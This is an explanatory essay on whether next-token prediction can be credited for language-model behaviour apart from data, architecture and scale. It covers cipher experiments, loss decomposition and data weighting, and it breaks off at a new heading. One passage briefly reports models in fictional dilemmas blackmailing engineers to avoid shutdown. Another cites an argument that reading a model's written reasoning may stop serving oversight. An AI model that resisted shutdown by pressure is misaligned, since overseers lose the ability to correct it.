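# Whether the pretraining objective can be separated from data, architecture and scale

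## What a language model is trained to do, and on what

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "The ferry leaves at", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, fairly high for "noon" and very low for "turnip". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The core of a language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

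The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two stages. In pretraining, developers train a base model on very large amounts of varied data to give it a broad base of information. In post-training, they refine that model for a particular use, such as answering questions or writing code.

### One sentence through pretraining

A tokenizer splits the training text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list. Most common words have their own token, and rare words are split into fragments. The sentence "The ferry leaves at nine." might become six tokens, one for each of the five words and one for the full stop. Each token has a number, and the network receives only these numbers, not the letters that spell each word.

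At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, using only the tokens to the left. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. For example, if the text reads "The ferry leaves at nine" and the network gave "nine" a probability of 1/8, the loss in base 2 is 3 bits. It would be 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and zero for a probability of 1. The average loss over all positions is the cross-entropy, and next-token prediction means training the network to lower it. Some writers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits and carries the same information.

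The last component is the optimiser, the rule that changes the weights. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the penalty, and the optimiser determines how far to move. The update makes "nine" slightly more probable after "The ferry leaves at". It also shifts the model's other predictions a little, because they depend on the same weights. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens. To generate text afterwards, the software draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

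The quantity that training minimises is the training objective, or loss. Everything else in a training run makes up the recipe:

- the data, or more exactly the data distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different texts turn up in training
- the architecture, which is the form of the network
- the tokenizer and the optimiser
- the scale, counted in parameters (another word for weights), training tokens and computing operations
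- any later training stages

An ingredient is any one part that a developer could replace, the objective included.

In code, these parts are easy to separate. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), which describes a software library for teaching and research, includes a complete pretraining script of about a dozen lines. Separate statements set the tokenizer (taken from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019), a dataset of web text and a network of 12 layers. A final statement passes the network, the data and an optimiser called AdamW to a trainer. A student can replace the attention rule (the part of the network that lets one token draw on earlier ones) without changing the surrounding layer or the training path. The script has no separate line for the loss because the trainer supplies it.

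### What has changed between generations, and what has stayed

That omission matches practice. *The Objective Wars*, an essay on the history of training objectives, describes next-token prediction as such a default that it barely registers as a choice. The task is older than the models that now use it. In 1951 Claude Shannon, at Bell Labs, had people guess the next letter of a passage to measure how predictable English is, and in 2003 Yoshua Bengio's group trained a neural network to predict the next word. Around 2018 it briefly seemed unclear which objective would prevail, because Google's BERT, which learned by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides, beat OpenAI's first GPT on the benchmarks of the day. GPT-3 settled the question in favor of next-token prediction in 2020 by performing many tasks from a prompt alone. Masked objectives like BERT's are now used mainly in systems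 that turn text into numerical representations for search and similar uses, and in diffusion models, which generate text by uncovering hidden tokens over several steps.

Most other ingredients have changed, scale most of all. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) compares four families of open models. A Stanford team's reproductions of GPT-2 used a dataset of about 9 billion tokens, repeated about 23 times. The Pythia models used 300 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, used 5.9 trillion. The architecture changed less. All four families are transformers, the attention-based design that Google researchers published in 2017. The OLMo models rescale the signals inside each layer at a different point from the older two families, and Olmo 3 adds another rescaling step inside attention to keep training stable.

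A leading open model of 2026 also mixes old and new parts. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports keeping the transformer and its "mixture of experts" layers, in which only a fraction of the weights work on any one token. The company replaced the attention mechanism with a compressed one that can handle a million tokens of context, rebuilt the connections between layers, and switched to a different optimiser, Muon. It pretrained the series' two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. Within months, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described using a variant of Muon for part of the attention weights and another update rule for the token tables.

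Developers rarely change one factor at a time, because they want a better model more than a clean comparison. Even *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which changed the architecture of Olmo 3 and tried to keep its other settings, could not keep them all. The new 7-billion-parameter model reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, but it also had slightly more parameters than the old one (7.0 against 6.8 billion) and a few other small changes to the training configuration. None of these differences looks large enough to explain a 35% reduction, but anyone attributing a subtler behaviour to the architecture has to consider them all.

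### Pretraining practice in 2026

Next-token prediction is still the standard pretraining loss. *NITP* (May 2026), which proposes an addition to this loss, calls next-token prediction the dominant paradigm for large language models. The leading closed laboratories do not publish their recipes, so the evidence about them is indirect. The best evidence is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He writes that the many methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and he proposes cross-entropy loss as a yardstick that companies could share. This fits ordinary next-token prediction well but does not quite establish that these laboratories use it, since a laboratory can measure the cross-entropy of a model whose training loss also contained other terms.

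Other terms are common in open models, where outsiders can check, so the training objective has already changed a little despite its reputation for never changing. In multi-token prediction, the network also predicts tokens further ahead, and the penalties are added together. Meta researchers proposed this in April 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 adopted it that December. DeepSeek-V4 keeps it unmodified. *The Objective Wars* lists Qwen3-Next, GLM, MiMo and Nemotron among the other open models that document it. Much of the appeal is faster generation, because the extra predictions serve as a draft that the model can check in one pass. The benefit to what the model learns is more contested.

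Some of the training after pretraining keeps the same loss and changes only the data. This is true of "mid-training" on selected text, and usually of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good example answers. Reinforcement learning has a different objective. The model writes whole answers, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check on a mathematical answer or a piece of code. DeepSeek-V4's post-training used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to produce a separate specialist model for each of several domains, such as mathematics and coding. A final stage trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities.

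Post-training's share of the training process depends heavily on whether it is measured in tokens or time. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the token counts for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: 5.93 trillion in pretraining, 150 billion in mid-training and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training is therefore under 1% of the total tokens. For the largest model in the family, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining, including mid-training, and about 9 days of post-training, which is roughly a sixth of the time. The shares differ partly because reinforcement learning uses computing power to generate text with the model itself. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that reinforcement learning used the most resources of any post-training stage for reasoning models, mainly to generate answers, and that developers seldom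 report this use. Reinforcement learning's share will probably grow as answers get longer.

Nobody outside the closed laboratories knows how they divide computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and small experiments are a weak guide to it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) worked out the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between the two stages. For a model with only 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. In the larger models it tested, extra reinforcement learning barely improved the chance of getting at least one right answer in sixteen attempts, and more pretraining could be the better use of the budget.

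Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki's proposal in December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have about the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives another comparison from Kaplan's data, in which GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower, at 137. How well these models predicted text at the end of pretraining therefore does not explain the differences in their scores. Because a finished chatbot has been trained on at least two objectives, attributing one of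 its habits to next-token prediction assumes that reinforcement learning did not produce it.

### Why researchers sort findings by their source

Language models are often withdrawn or replaced soon after a paper documents some odd behaviour in them, and readers then want to know whether they can still learn anything from the result. One common approach is to ask where the behaviour comes from. Next-token prediction has outlasted every change of architecture and a several-thousandfold growth in data, so behaviour that comes from it should also appear in the next model. Behaviour that comes from one particular training recipe may disappear when the recipe changes.

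A language model may miscount the letters in a word. It may also do better on questions whose correct answer is a common phrase than on equally hard questions whose answer is a rare one. The miscounting seems to come from the tokenizer, since the network receives token numbers instead of letters, and a model that read single characters might not have this problem. The gap between common and rare answers seems to come from learning to give probable text a high probability. If so, changing the tokenizer won't remove it. Both explanations are plausible, and each implies something different about whether a later model will have the same weakness, which matters to a company deciding whether to build around it or wait for the next release.

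The answer matters more for safety research. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote about GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that appeared able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out any reasoning, where earlier models had managed only basic word problems. OpenAI has not published what changed, but Greenblatt guessed in *ryan greenblatt's shortform* that the jump came from architectural changes that let the network perform more sequential steps. He added that an increase in the scale of pretraining could also explain it. He argued that if the next few generations bring similar jumps, reading a model's written reasoning will stop being a useful way to oversee it.

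The same gap covers much of what people most want to know about leading models. In May 2026 Greenblatt complained of "very little confirmed public information" about why they behave as well as they appear to and which training factors matter most for that. He said people with access to rumours and private information can form a tolerable picture. Just after he posted, Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, which follows up earlier experiments where models in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Greenblatt welcomed the detail but thought it nowhere near enough for a reasonably complete understanding. For now, outsiders who attribute a frontier model's behaviour to its objective or recipe are mostly extrapolating from open models whose recipes are public.

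Even with better disclosure, the objective would be hard to separate from the data, because what a model learns from the same objective depends on the data. Suppose three copies of a network are trained with the same optimiser and next-token loss, but on different sequences. The first gets the results of fair coin flips. However long it trains, it can do no better than give heads and tails a probability of one half each, for a loss of 1 bit per flip. The second gets DNA, written in four letters. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 2 bits per letter, and the model gets below that by learning regularities in genomes. The third gets English. With 26 letters and a space, uniform guessing gives a loss of about 4.75 bits per character, while Shannon's experiments with human guessers implied a figure between 0.6 and 1.3. The difference comes from what makes English predictable, from spelling and grammar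 to what people tend to write about a given subject.

All three runs use the same loss, but one model learns to continue a sentence, another learns to continue a gene, and the third learns that a coin is fair. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine what a model learns. A researcher who attributes a chatbot's behaviour to next-token prediction must mean next-token prediction combined with something about human text, but usually doesn't mention the text.

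## Stating the claim that a behaviour comes from the objective

The best-developed argument that a behaviour comes from the objective also mentions the training text. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) propose studying a language model by first working out what problem its training required it to solve. They call this the teleological approach, from the Greek word for goal, and first circulated it in 2023. The "autoregression" in the title is next-token prediction.

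They compare such networks to the human back. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, and humans, who walk upright, get back pain. A network trained to predict text may likewise have odd weaknesses when someone uses it to sort a list or decode a cipher.

### What the approach predicts

The approach borrows from the psychologist John Anderson, who described the problem facing a cognitive system by its goal, its environment and its computational limits. For a language model, these are the objective (next-word prediction), the data (Internet text) and the architecture (the transformer). McCoy and colleagues describe a neural network as a statistical system and say that the task and the text together determine which statistics it learns. Evidence for the approach therefore supports a claim about the objective, data and architecture together.

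The predictions follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose the task is to decode a message in a simple cipher. The model should give the most probable output given the input, which is the one with the largest product P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate answer fits the cipher text. The second, the prior, measures how common the candidate is as a piece of writing. Only one answer fits exactly, so a perfect decoder would give every other candidate a likelihood of zero, and the prior would make no difference.

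A trained network's estimates are rarely that clear-cut. Suppose the right answer contains the words "their names were chanted", and the network gives it a likelihood of 0.9, against 0.05 for the same sentence with "changed". If the second sentence is a hundred times more common, multiplying likelihood by relative frequency gives 0.9 for the right answer and 5 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer scores higher. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 made this mistake in one of the tests.

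McCoy and colleagues draw three predictions from this:

- **Output probability.** Accuracy should rise with the probability of the correct answer, because the prior then favours it.
- **Task probability.** Accuracy should be higher on tasks that are common in the training text. A model that has met few examples of a task will have noisier likelihoods.
- **Input probability.** Unfamiliar inputs should sometimes lower accuracy for the same reason. The effect should be weaker, since networks usually cope better with new inputs to a familiar task than with new tasks.

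### The original experiments

The team chose 11 tasks, most of which a short program could do perfectly, and gave them to five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Meta's Llama 3. They asked each question plainly, usually with 100 examples per condition. Their main example was the shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12 because puzzle forums use it to hide spoilers. It is no more complex than a shift of 12.

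The probable outputs were ordinary news sentences, and the improbable ones were the same sentences with unlikely words swapped in and the word order shuffled. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the improbable ones. Across five tasks, output probability had a statistically significant effect for all but two combinations of task and model, and in one of those two, Gemini 1.0 scored zero throughout.

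Task frequency made an even larger difference. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common online, and under 3% at every other shift. Some of its wrong answers were famous lines. For example, it decoded a message about a university professor, written with a shift of 10, as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The Bayesian argument predicts this for a model that can barely decode the cipher, because its answer then depends almost entirely on the prior. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts but still did best at 13.

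Input probability mattered least, as predicted. GPT-4 correctly wrote 21% of probable sentences in rot-13 and 11% of improbable ones. Input probability had a large effect only when models had to give a public figure's birthday, which nobody can work out from the name alone.

The makers of these models have long since replaced them, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The scores are still useful as a first test of the argument, but the later repeats are a better test.

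### Repeats on later models

The models may have failed partly because nobody had let them work through the problem. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time, writing out each step. They chose seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into two tokens, so that the number of tokens could not explain a difference between common words and nonsense. Accuracy rose from zero for most shifts to an average of 32%, but it still ranged from 26% for the least probable strings to 70% for the most probable. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, even though that shift takes the most steps if the model can count in either direction.

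The same study gave GPT-4 an equivalent task using numbers instead of letters, and it scored almost perfectly, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. Still, the results were not pure recall, because accuracy tended to fall as the number of steps grew. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model was reasoning noisily, helped by memory and biased towards probable answers.

OpenAI's o1 was a harder test because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller in percentage points.

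The effect of task frequency, by contrast, had nearly disappeared. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. The gap returned on harder tests. For example, when all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Sometimes the difference appeared only in the number of reasoning tokens. o1 formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second task.

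Tests from 2025 and 2026 are more scattered. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than the shift of 3. That suggests reasoning training reduces the dependence on familiar tasks. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, did better still, so reasoning training can't be the only thing that reduces it. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate better instructions for a task, and reports larger gains on uncommon shifts than on common ones. It suggests that the new instructions help models wrap round from the end of the alphabet to the start. Wrapping round cannot be the whole difficulty, because half the alphabet wraps round at a shift of 13 and models do well at that shift.

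The most similar recent result is about counting. McCoy and colleagues had found that models often counted a list of words more accurately when the total was a multiple of 10. In May 2026 Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols, such as a row of a's, in increasingly long sequences. Each model counted exactly up to some length and then failed. Beyond that length, the wrong answers clustered on round numbers, most often 500. Reasoning versions used several times as many tokens but gained little, and some did worse.

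Dai and Fan trace the breakdown in counting to a limited supply of internal states that work like fingers for counting on. That explanation concerns the network more than the loss. The guess of 500 looks more like an effect of the prior, because round numbers are common in writing. One wrong answer can therefore have two sources, one for the model losing count and another for the number it then gave.

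### Which predictions would survive a different corpus

Each prediction has a general form and a detail that comes from the Internet. If puzzle forums had settled on a shift of 12 instead of 13, the same network with the same loss would presumably have become good at 12. The general claim that models do better on tasks they have seen often would still hold, but models would no longer show the paper's memorable result of doing better with a shift of 13 than with 12.

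The tests on Pig Latin, the children's game of moving a word's first consonants to the end and adding "ay", come close to showing this. Players disagree about words that begin with a vowel, and "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". Next-token prediction does not itself favour "way" over "hay". McCoy and colleagues searched a large public collection of text and found the four versions 68, 46, 26 and 8 times respectively. The models' accuracy at writing each version broadly followed those counts, even though the versions differ by only one letter, and only in the minority of words that begin with a vowel.

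Input probability is in the same position. A model trained on another country's newspapers would know other people's birthdays.

The effect of output probability is the most likely to persist across models, because almost any body of human writing makes some sentences far more likely than others. A model trained on different text should still favour likely sentences, though the sentences themselves would differ. Changing the data would remove this preference only if the new data had no such unevenness, as with random strings of letters. The effect also depends on the model being unsure of the answer. Once a model is good enough at a task to give wrong candidates almost no likelihood, the prior no longer affects its answer, and more scale or better training can bring that about for any given task. The claim that a model's errors will lean towards common text when it is unsure is weaker than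 the claim that language models are bad at ciphers, but it is much more likely to hold for the next model.

### Naming the contrast

None of these experiments changed how a model was trained. Apart from the comparisons between models, each tested the same trained network on two kinds of question. This shows that accuracy depends on probability, but attributing that dependence to the objective relies on the Bayesian derivation, which depends on very few of the objective's details. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any system that learns statistically to be sensitive to task frequency. A model trained to fill in hidden words would probably meet both conditions.

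A claim that a behaviour comes from the objective should be stated so that an experiment could contradict it. One workable form is that behaviour B comes from objective O rather than objective O′ if B persists when researchers replace the data, architecture, tokenizer or scale, and disappears when they replace O with O′. The claim has to specify the range of replacements, because no behaviour survives every possible dataset; "any large collection of human writing" would be a reasonable range. It also has to specify O′, which most such claims leave out.

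*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares two systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't help much with whisking an egg. It is true that this system is a next-token predictor, but that doesn't explain why it is better at baseball, because the baking system is one too. A feature that two systems share can't explain a difference between them, and here the difference comes from the training data.

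The same test sorts out what the cipher results can support:

| Contrast | What differs | What can take the credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decodes rot-13 better than rot-12 | How often each cipher occurs in the training text | The data, given a system that learns from frequency |
| GPT-4 decodes probable sentences better than improbable ones, while a short decoding program is equally accurate on both | Only GPT-4 has learned from text | Learning the probabilities of text, by whatever objective |
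| GPT-4 leans towards probable sentences more than a matched model trained to fill in hidden words | The objective alone | Next-token prediction, if the difference exists |

Only the last row would strictly justify saying "it comes from next-token prediction", and none of these studies measured it. The middle row supports the broader claim that the behaviour comes from statistical text modelling in general. That claim is still useful to a company deciding whether to trust a model on questions with improbable answers. If the next model will also be pulled towards common text, the company doesn't need to know whether next-token prediction in particular is the cause.

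The o1 result cannot show what happens without next-token prediction, because OpenAI added an objective and, as far as outsiders can tell, kept the old one. McCoy and colleagues count both parts of the outcome as support for their approach. They say o1 improved because OpenAI trained it to reason, and stayed sensitive to probability because it had probably also learned to predict text. They conclude that a full analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation applied to a system. This is sensible, but it makes the approach hard to refute. Almost any mixture of improvement and remaining weakness would have fitted, because the theory did not predict the size of either.

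*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a dispute with the same problem. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University holds that reasoning models are ordinary language models with more specific training ("There is no extra magic") and that they work by something close to retrieval from their training data. Bubeck's claim is about how the models were trained, and rerunning the tests on newer models would check it. But a good score would not refute Kambhampati, who already expects more training examples to raise the difficulty at which models fail. Separating the two views would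 require a task on which they predict different results.

### The dispute over "just a next-token predictor"

Some writers go much further and say that because a language model is just a next-token predictor, it doesn't really answer questions, reason or understand. Grzankowski and colleagues object on two grounds.

Their first objection is that functions change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water displacer even though people use it as a lubricant, because its makers designed it to displace water and have hardly altered it since. A chatbot is like Play-Doh because, after pretraining, its developers optimise it for answering questions and giving advice. The argument works for finished chatbots but not for a base model fresh from pretraining, which on this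 reasoning still has its original function.

The second objection compares the slogan with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams set out in the 1960s and Richard Dawkins made famous. This view holds that genes are the only real units of natural selection. Critics replied that although genes are copied, it is whole organisms that live or die, and that a biologist who looks only at genes will miss how genomes and bodies are organized. Grzankowski and colleagues think tokens are like genes in this respect. The software does assemble a paragraph one token at a time, but describing that process leaves out the grammar and structure the network had to learn to do it well.

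They support this by pointing to attention, since a model that used only the last token would answer questions badly. This argument is less convincing because next-token prediction already draws on all the preceding text, so a defender of the slogan can accept everything they say about attention. The stronger point is that knowing the objective does not tell anyone what the network learned in order to meet it.

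In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that sceptics confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does when it works on a problem. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Many neuroscientists also believe that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, and the person isn't thinking about that either. Alexander argues that the same should hold for a network trained by next-token prediction. His best example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is plainly a next-token task. The researchers found that the model tracks its position in the line using helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating them, a mechanism that nobody could have inferred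 from the loss.

Alexander and McCoy and colleagues both argue from evolution, and their conclusions are compatible. Alexander uses it to show that the training goal need not appear in a system's thinking. McCoy and colleagues use it to show that the goal leaves traces in what a system does easily and where it fails. A bad back, for example, can be a trace of ancestors who walked on four legs, even though the person who has it is not thinking about walking that way. Alexander accepts that training leaves such traces when he writes that each system's strengths and weaknesses depend on the prediction tasks that trained it.

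Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the underlying mistake the "Redescription Fallacy" in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Someone commits it by arguing that a system cannot have some capacity because a simpler description of the system is also true. A piano is a set of hammers hitting strings, but it still produces harmony. For the argument to be valid, a critic would need evidence that hammers and strings, or next-token predictions, can't be organised to produce the capacity in question. Millière and Buckner add that a model's objective, architecture, size and training data are often not enough to settle such questions, so researchers also have to study the trained model's behaviour and internal workings. Unlike the slogan, the teleological approach meets this standard, because McCoy and colleagues use the objective to form hypotheses, which they then test,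 and claim only that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, not that it cannot do them.

Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the reductive view by quoting the philosopher Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, who wrote that many tasks demanding intelligence "can be reduced to next-token prediction". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan replies that he never meant this reductively and should have written "cast as" instead of "reduced to".

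Shanahan still wants people to remember what the core of these systems does, because chatbots talk so much like people that users forget how differently they work. Words such as "believes" bring in assumptions that may not hold. A person who believes that a pot is full can look and change their mind. A network that only maps text to probabilities can't do anything until someone builds a program around it, and a plain chatbot still can't look in the pot. He thinks talk of belief becomes more appropriate as developers add images, web access and robot bodies. His argument is about how to describe a system, and it doesn't support a forecast that the system will fail at a particular task.

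His distinction between the network and the program around it does matter for attributions, because a change to the program can alter behaviour without any change to the training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to the web tools of a genetics database. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. McCoy and colleagues also noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks when it did so. Anyone testing where a behaviour comes from therefore has to keep the tools, the method of choosing tokens and the rest of the recipe the same on both sides of the comparison.

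## What the loss function fixes and what it leaves open

We can work out part of what an objective contributes from its formula, without training a model. The coin flips, DNA and English in the first section had different lowest possible losses because some sequences are more predictable than others. A short derivation makes this exact and shows where data, architecture and scale come in.

### Splitting the loss in two

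Call the data's probability for a text p(x) and the model's probability q(x). The expected loss is the average of −log q(x), with each text counted as often as it occurs. Adding and subtracting the average of log p(x) splits it into two parts:

expected loss = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first part is the entropy of the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives this decomposition for whole sequences, and it also holds for a single next token.

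Suppose "cat" follows "the" with probability 0.7 in some corpus, and "dog" follows it with probability 0.3. The entropy is 0.611 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), which is the lowest loss any model can achieve on this corpus. A model that gives each word a probability of one half scores 0.693, so its divergence from the corpus distribution is 0.082. On a second corpus, where the two words are equally common, that model is optimal, and a model that matches the first corpus exactly scores 0.780. The loss function is the same in both cases, so it doesn't by itself determine which model is better.

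The entropy depends only on the data, while the divergence also depends on the model and how it is trained. The network may be too small to represent the right probabilities, the optimiser may not find them, or there may be too little text to estimate them from. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so developers see only the sum of the two. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, they can't tell how much of the remaining 1.9 a better model could remove.

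The logarithm matters too, because it makes matching the data's probabilities the best strategy. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, which Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, define as giving the true distribution a strictly better expected result than any other prediction. Many plausible scores aren't strictly proper. If the penalty were one minus the probability given to the right word, the best strategy on the first corpus would be to give "cat" a probability of 1 and "dog" a probability of 0. Squared error over the full set of probabilities is also strictly proper, and it has the same optimum as the logarithm, 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog".

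### The border between objective and data

Developers can make some texts count for more than others by weighting their losses. If text x has weight w(x), the expected loss becomes Σ p(x) w(x) [−log q(x)]. Dividing by the average weight, which is a constant, turns this into the ordinary loss on a corpus where text x has probability proportional to w(x)p(x). Weighting the loss therefore has the same effect on the expected loss as resampling the data, up to that constant factor.

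If a corpus is 80% web text and 20% code, counting every piece of code four times in the loss gives the two equal total weight, so the model is in effect training on a 50/50 mix. The same applies to single words. If "cat" follows "the" 70% of the time and another word follows it the other 30%, weighting "cat" by 3/7 in that position makes the split 50/50, and the optimal model changes accordingly. A developer could correctly describe either change as a new objective or a new dataset.

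The border between objective and data is therefore partly a convention, and anyone who attributes a behaviour to the objective needs to choose a convention. The simplest is to treat the unweighted loss as the objective and any weights as part of the data. Other cases are harder to assign. Most people would call random masking a different objective, but *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an implicit form of data augmentation. Weights also can't introduce new texts, because a text that never occurs in the data has a probability of zero whatever its weight.

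The identity holds for the expected loss, which training only estimates from samples. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that reweighting and resampling give the same average update but different noise around it. In one of the paper's toy problems, a group that should have made up 60% of the data made up only 10%, so each of its examples got a weight of 6. The resulting rare, large updates pushed the model to a worse solution even when it started close to the best one. With resampled data, the model stayed near the best solution.

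A recent experiment on language models favours weighting instead. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 27.67 to 38.59. That gain alone is compatible with the identity, under which the doubled weight is equivalent to a 7:2 mix. But the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27. Across the whole experiment, weighting reached better combinations of the two scores than changing the mix to 3:1 or 1:1 did.

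These are mostly single runs, the weights took effect only after a warm-up period, and the optimisers rescale updates in ways the identity doesn't account for. Still, the two studies together make it hard to treat weighting and resampling as interchangeable in practice. They have the same target, but how training approaches it depends on the optimiser and on which examples the model sees.

### Contexts that never occur

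The expected loss weights each context by its frequency, so the model's predictions for a context that never occurs don't affect it. The model still outputs probabilities if a user types in such a context. Those probabilities come from the model's inductive bias, which is the tendency of its architecture and optimiser to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, tested this with a tiny artificial language. Every string, such as "aabb", is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules describe the language: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training. A model could still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's.

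A transformer trained in the ordinary way on this language followed the first rule in 43.7% of its completions of such prompts, averaged over 20 runs, while an untrained one never did. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more versions with an extra term in the loss, one to encourage the behaviour and one to discourage it. All three versions reached the same minimal loss on the original language but differed widely in how often they followed the rule. The loss on that language therefore could not have produced the 43.7%, which the team attributes to inductive bias. This does not settle whether the bias comes from the transformer, and a follow-up paper, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), notes that the behaviour might be specific to that architecture or to the artificial language.

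Very few contexts are strictly impossible in real text, but many are extremely rare, and the loss barely constrains the model's predictions on those. Suppose the model's predictions are 5 nats worse than they could be on one context in a million. Its average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats, which is too small to notice. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. They start from a data distribution on which a perfect predictor would have this ability, and construct a second distribution, as close to the first in divergence as they like, on which a perfect predictor would lack it. The two distributions differ only in their predictions on long prompts full of examples, which become rarer as they get longer.

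The proof shows that a model could have low loss without learning in context. It doesn't show that training would find such a model, and real models do learn in context. It's reasonable to conclude that low loss alone doesn't guarantee in-context learning, and that a full explanation has to include why training finds the useful solution.

### Predicting in a different order

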